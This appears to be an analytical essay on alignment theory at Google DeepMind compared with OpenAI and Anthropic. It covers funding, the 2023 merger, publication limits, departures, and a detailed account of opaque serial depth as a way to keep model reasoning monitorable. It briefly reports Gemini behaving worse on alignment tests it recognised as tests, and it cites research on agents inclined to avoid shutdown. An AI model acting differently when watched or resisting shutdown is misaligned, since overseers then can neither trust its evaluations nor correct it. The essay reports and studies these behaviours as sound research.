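OpenAI and Anthropic now help pay for outside researchers' theory work. Anthropic has backed UK AISI's Alignment Project since its launch in July 2025. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which brought the fund to £27 million. AISI explains in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

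OpenAI justified its grant by comparative advantage. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says that laboratories like its own are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It says outsiders can do other useful research just as well, including conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any one company's plans. OpenAI adds that such work could matter most if today's main methods stop working as AI improves.

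This is a sensible reason to fund universities, but it applies to DeepMind too. Everitt and Brown-Cohen could also have done their proofs at a university, and DeepMind employed them anyway. Comparative advantage therefore describes OpenAI's choice but doesn't explain why DeepMind chose differently.

The sums are also modest. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and 60 grants. The average grant is about £450,000, so OpenAI's money would cover roughly 12 projects. Not all of the funded projects are theory. Of the three AISI describes as examples, only one clearly fits the definition used here. In that project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In the other two, LawZero is building an AI system designed to be safe,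 and two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are testing a more predictable way to train networks.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) does not list Google DeepMind among the fund's backers, although Sydney Levine, a DeepMind research scientist, sits on the fund's advisory board. DeepMind's absence doesn't show a lack of interest, since it pays some theorists directly and they already work with people at AISI.

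Grants support theory less securely than permanent posts do. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI had planned to open a second round of grants that summer. The fund also came much too late to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had done so little theory on agents before 2025.

### Which explanation fits the three histories

The explanation based on leaders' beliefs about what works fits Anthropic best. Its founders were committed and stayed in control, so neither a lack of patrons nor a loss of staff can explain why it produced no series of theorems about agents. Its 2021 funding plans already reflected a preference for experiments.

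Leaders' beliefs explain OpenAI's case less well, because its 2022 statement came after Christiano had left. Leike and his co-authors may have been describing what the remaining staff were good at. A simpler explanation for the years from 2018 to 2021 is that OpenAI had a small group of theorists and then lost them. Leaders' beliefs matter more in explaining the years after that, when OpenAI had the money to rebuild the group but spent it mainly on experiments.

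The biggest reason DeepMind sustained more alignment theory is that Everitt, Krakovna and Orseau stayed for years and nobody stopped them from working on it. The company's leaders do not seem to have believed in theory much more than their rivals did. Legg's own safety plan contained no theorems, and the causal work was outside the team's three big bets.

Continuity cannot create a research programme, though, so it explains the difference only in combination with the earlier explanations. DeepMind had hired people who wanted to study agents, partly through the circle around Legg and Hutter, while Anthropic had no such group to keep.

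Patronage is the least well supported of the three explanations. Legg probably made DeepMind a friendlier place for theorists, and Shah's remark about unnecessary spending suggests that somebody senior wanted a safety team for its own sake. But Sutskever gave his team at least as much support, and it produced mostly experiments. To show that Legg's support made the difference, someone would have to find a time when DeepMind's theorists were likely to lose their jobs and he prevented it.

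## What the 2023 merger with Google Brain changed

DeepMind's alignment theorists stayed and nobody stopped their work, but for years the company existed mainly to do research. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and gave the combined company the job of building Google's main AI models. If the focus on research had sustained the alignment theory, that work should have weakened as the focus disappeared.

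OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The merger followed less than five months later and was probably a response to the same threat. A change at DeepMind after April 2023 could therefore have come from the merger or from the whole industry's turn to language models. Comparing DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic can partly separate these two causes, because both companies went through that turn without a merger.

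### Theory papers by year

The table counts DeepMind's main formal papers on alignment. A complete search would add some, especially from the Causal Incentives Working Group.

| Period | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Objectives that remove a reason to influence part of the world; a definition of an agent |
| 2023, before the merger | 1 | When training leaves an agent inclined to avoid shutdown |
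| 2023, after the merger | 1 | Doubly-efficient debate |
| 2024 | 2 | Causal models in robust agents; a measure of goal-directedness |
| 2025 | 2 | World models in general agents; prover-estimator debate |
| 2026, to early October | 1 | Opaque serial depth |

DeepMind published three of these papers in the 16 months before the merger and six in the three and a half years after it, so the rate fell from about 2.3 papers a year to 1.7. At the earlier rate, it would have published eight after the merger. If papers appear at random around a steady average of eight for that period, there is about a 31% chance of six or fewer, so the fall could easily be chance. The Working Group's own output also shows no clear break at the merger, with four papers in 2022, six in 2023 and three in 2024.

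Papers lag behind the decisions that lead to them, so the 2024 paper on robust agents may have been well under way by April 2023. The papers from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that the theory work continued after the merger.

Theory became a smaller part of the safety team's work, and most of the new staff worked on other things. The team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024 while its formal output stayed flat or fell slightly, so formal output per person probably dropped by half or more.

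### From avoiding Gemini to working on it

According to Sifted, DeepMind's early premise was that its staff would do research without having to make money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash for that freedom. The freedom was never complete, since DeepMind sold services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had been profitable since 2020.

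After the merger, DeepMind's main task was Gemini, Google's family of language models. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that, over the preceding year, DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors, whose work on protein structure won a Nobel Prize. Some went to Gemini projects and others to different scientific work, such as genomics and nuclear fusion.

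The safety team also changed direction, but apparently later. In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar write that the team is "now fully in the midgame" and focuses "more on landing things in production."

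They give three reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that alignment progress should carry over. Some choices made now may also persist in later models. And if progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini could do the research themselves, so the team would need to align those models.

Deep Alignment, a newer part of the team, looks for projects that should still matter for future systems and works with the Gemini teams to put them into use. The interpretability researchers also moved toward practical work. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler features, but got mostly negative results when they tried to use them. They now work more on tools such as probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity, and Google has built some of these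 into Gemini.

DeepMind announced Gemini in May 2023, after the merger, so a team that avoided Gemini's priorities must have done so inside the merged company. The merger therefore didn't immediately end the team's freedom from products. Shah and Farquhar describe the change as recent and attribute it to progress in AI rather than to a reorganisation. They were writing about their own employer and might have left out pressure from management, but their explanation is plausible because it resembles the argument OpenAI's alignment researchers made in 2022.

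Formal work still appears in three parts of the team's summary: opaque serial depth under monitoring, prover-estimator debate under oversight, and the theorem about world models under "Causal Alignment". The causal work was outside the team's three big bets in 2024, so its separate heading suggests that it hadn't become a lower priority. Shah and Farquhar hope it will lead to practical tools and a general theory of what an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. The team also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, so it may support more theory than its own papers show.

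### Opaque serial depth

The theory has also moved closer to the models that companies build. The newest of these results, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. They break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then count the operations along the longest path, so operations that can happen at the same time count only once. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. Counting a network's layers would be a cruder measure, because one kind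 of layer can do more work in sequence than another.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one activation function, for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds of addition and one activation function, for a depth of 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

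The total is 9. For a language model, someone must first mark which points in the computation are interpretable, such as the words of the prompt and the chain of thought. Let $f^u$ be the function that produces interpretable point $u$ from the interpretable points before it. Then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\, \text{Depth}(f^u),$$

where $\text{Depth}$ is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the function and isn't unreasonably large. The limit on size is necessary because a gigantic lookup table could store every answer in advance, and long reasoning would then look shallow.

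Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For the smallest model in Gemma 3, a family of models whose designs Google has released, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model handles. At 32,768 tokens this is 4,490, and doubling the number of tokens adds only 8. The bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662.

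Other designs could greatly increase the depth. If the smallest Gemma model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its opaque serial depth stays at about 4,490, because each token is readable. If it instead fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times without writing anything, the bound on its depth would be about 4.5 million. A model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries would have no fixed bound, because it could keep adding to earlier hidden work.

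Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound on a model's depth in seconds, whereas a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The program overestimates the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28%. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma model with about 12 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But their test model had 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, so part of the difference could come from having fewer layers.

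The measure's main weakness is that its result can depend heavily on what someone decides counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to a model that writes a passage by revising many tokens at once over several steps. If the intermediate versions are judged unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model. If they are judged readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's.

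Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Roughly, a model's text counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material, and its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or made the text stand for some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins. The rule is fairly permissive because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change whether the text counts as interpretable, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible.

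Redwood's researchers also point out that OpenAI's chief scientist used a similar idea in response to concerns about the design of its model Astra. He said that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". So the question DeepMind's theorists formalised had become a practical one for their competitors.

Unlike the results on reward and shutdown, this theory is about networks rather than idealised agents, and it gives a company that builds models a reason to prefer one design over another. It is linked to measurement at least as closely as theory was in the gridworlds. A product company may be most willing to support work of this kind, but one paper is not enough to establish a trend.

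### The 2025 limits on publication

DeepMind's openness had helped attract researchers. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), and some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

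Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work including results that showed Google's models performing worse than others and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers, including ones with sensitive details about Gemini. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the paper that introduced the transformer today.

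DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. Her doubt goes beyond the reported embargo, which concerned generative AI.

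Safety theory doesn't appear in any of these accounts. DeepMind's theorem about general agents and its prover-estimator protocol both came out later in 2025, and neither contains anything useful about how to build Gemini. The safety team even published an unflattering result about Gemini, which behaved worse in some alignment tests when it identified them as tests. The restrictions evidently still allowed the team to publish some of its work.

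However, publication counts can't rule out a delay. At about two theory papers a year, a six-month embargo would hold back roughly one paper when it began, and the yearly totals would then return to normal. The team seems to have mentioned its work on prover-estimator debate in 2024, some time before the paper appeared. But theorems often take a long time to finish, and the first version of this one still had an error.

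The limits could also affect what theorists write about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave exact bounds for Gemma but not for Gemini, whose design is secret. They may have had no choice, or may have preferred a model whose design outsiders could check.

Secrecy is more likely to have held back experiments than theorems. Shah and Farquhar write that the team has not yet published most of its debate experiments or most of its work on safety mitigations. They give no reason, and the debate experiments may just be unfinished. If secrecy did have this effect, DeepMind's published work would look more theoretical than its research as a whole.

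### Departures from DeepMind

After the merger, DeepMind also found it harder to keep researchers. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of hires for these roles in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later.

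Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But rival companies were also offering very high pay and shares that could soon be worth a lot. Of the people who left DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is an obvious choice for someone who wants to prove theorems about agents.

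Zeki's figures don't list theorists separately. Brown-Cohen, Piliouras and Orseau were all still at DeepMind in 2026, so the wider losses had not emptied the group. Luck may have played a part. If each of four theorists had a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, there would be only a 28% chance that all four remained after three years.

The safety team lost Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about why optimal agents tend to seek power before he joined. He resigned in June 2026 after more than two years. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he left after failing to prevent a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work. His campaign had begun with Google's sales to the US Department of Homeland Security. His explanation does not suggest that theory had lost its place at DeepMind, as his departure alone might.

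Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, citing Business Insider, reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas. Google had also said in May that it still agreed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, later resigned from DeepMind over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The two resignations show that a small research programme can lose people over decisions that have nothing to do with research, but they don't show that DeepMind was pushing theorists out.

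### Safety teams and their leaders

After the merger, Google DeepMind reorganised its safety work several times. In February 2024 it created the AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies how robots and AI systems can work with people. The organisation combined DeepMind's existing safety teams with new groups working on the safety of generative models. The theorists now belonged to an organisation that had to address the safety of current products as well as AGI.

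In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company built its models. The move added people who worked on the effects of current systems, but there is no sign that it added alignment theorists.

Google moved people in the opposite direction two years later. It decided to transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). That division handles lobbying and public policy.

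The responsibility team was separate from Shah's alignment team. It tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Some of its members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. A few asked to join research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

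Google said it was bringing its responsibility teams closer together so that they could do more to inform the safety of its models. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Helen King, an executive in charge of the responsibility work, gave the team assurances about its access, computing power, headcount and freedom to publish outside the company. It is too early to know whether Google will keep them. The critics' argument about access is strong, because Google made the same argument in 2024 to justify moving teams into DeepMind.

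Although the transfer has no direct bearing on alignment theory, it shows that Google is willing to move a safety team out of DeepMind over its members' objections. The alignment team's place there may therefore be less secure than its long history suggests.

A few weeks earlier, on 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis had given up daily control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president of Google, reporting to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis list Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and developers.

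Three engineers told Nolan that the change would cost DeepMind some of its independence and shift power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London. Kavukcuoglu is also a DeepMind insider who has been there for 13 years and started its deep learning team.

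The main question for theorists is whether Kavukcuoglu shares the founders' willingness to pay for safety research that the company doesn't strictly need, which Shah had credited to DeepMind's founding mission. The August messages contain a general concern that AGI should go well, but nothing about the alignment team or its budget.

In September, Shane Legg, the founder most likely to act as a patron, launched the DeepMind Institute and warned that AI's capabilities must not outrun safety controls, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Its aims include making complex academic research accessible to the public.

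The DeepMind Institute describes itself as a platform for publishing and discussing ideas about a world with AGI, and says its essays are not Google's official view. The first essays cover subjects such as economic policy and utopian thinking. In one of them, Shah and Dragan argue that developers should keep AI reasoning readable, a policy for which opaque serial depth provides mathematical support. The institute therefore gives safety researchers a wider audience, but nothing in its description suggests that it employs theorists or protects their jobs.

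### The merger or language models

The turn towards production work could have happened without the merger, since a separate DeepMind would probably have done more work on language models anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic also put most of their alignment effort into experiments on language models. Anthropic planned computationally intensive research from 2021, and OpenAI published its case for training current models before it released ChatGPT. DeepMind was already moving the same way before April 2023, with Irving's team training Sparrow to answer questions.

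Competition could also explain the limits on publication. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before the merger, and gave competition as one of its reasons. DeepMind would have faced the same rivals without the merger. Limits on publication were a bigger change for DeepMind, though, because it had been unusually open.

The merger's own effect is easier to see in DeepMind's responsibilities and in Google's control over it. Before the merger, DeepMind could leave much of the work of building language models for Google's products to Google Brain, the company's other large AI laboratory. Afterwards, DeepMind was the laboratory responsible for Gemini. The merger also made it more natural for Google to treat DeepMind's teams as parts of one company, and the transfers of 2024 and 2026 fit that pattern. The cause is still uncertain, because Google might have taken closer control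 of DeepMind even without the merger once AI became central to its business.

DeepMind has so far kept producing alignment theory despite losing much of its openness and its freedom from product work, which makes it less likely that either was essential. It would be a harder test if the researchers behind the theory left or Kavukcuoglu reassigned them. Neither had been publicly reported by early October 2026.
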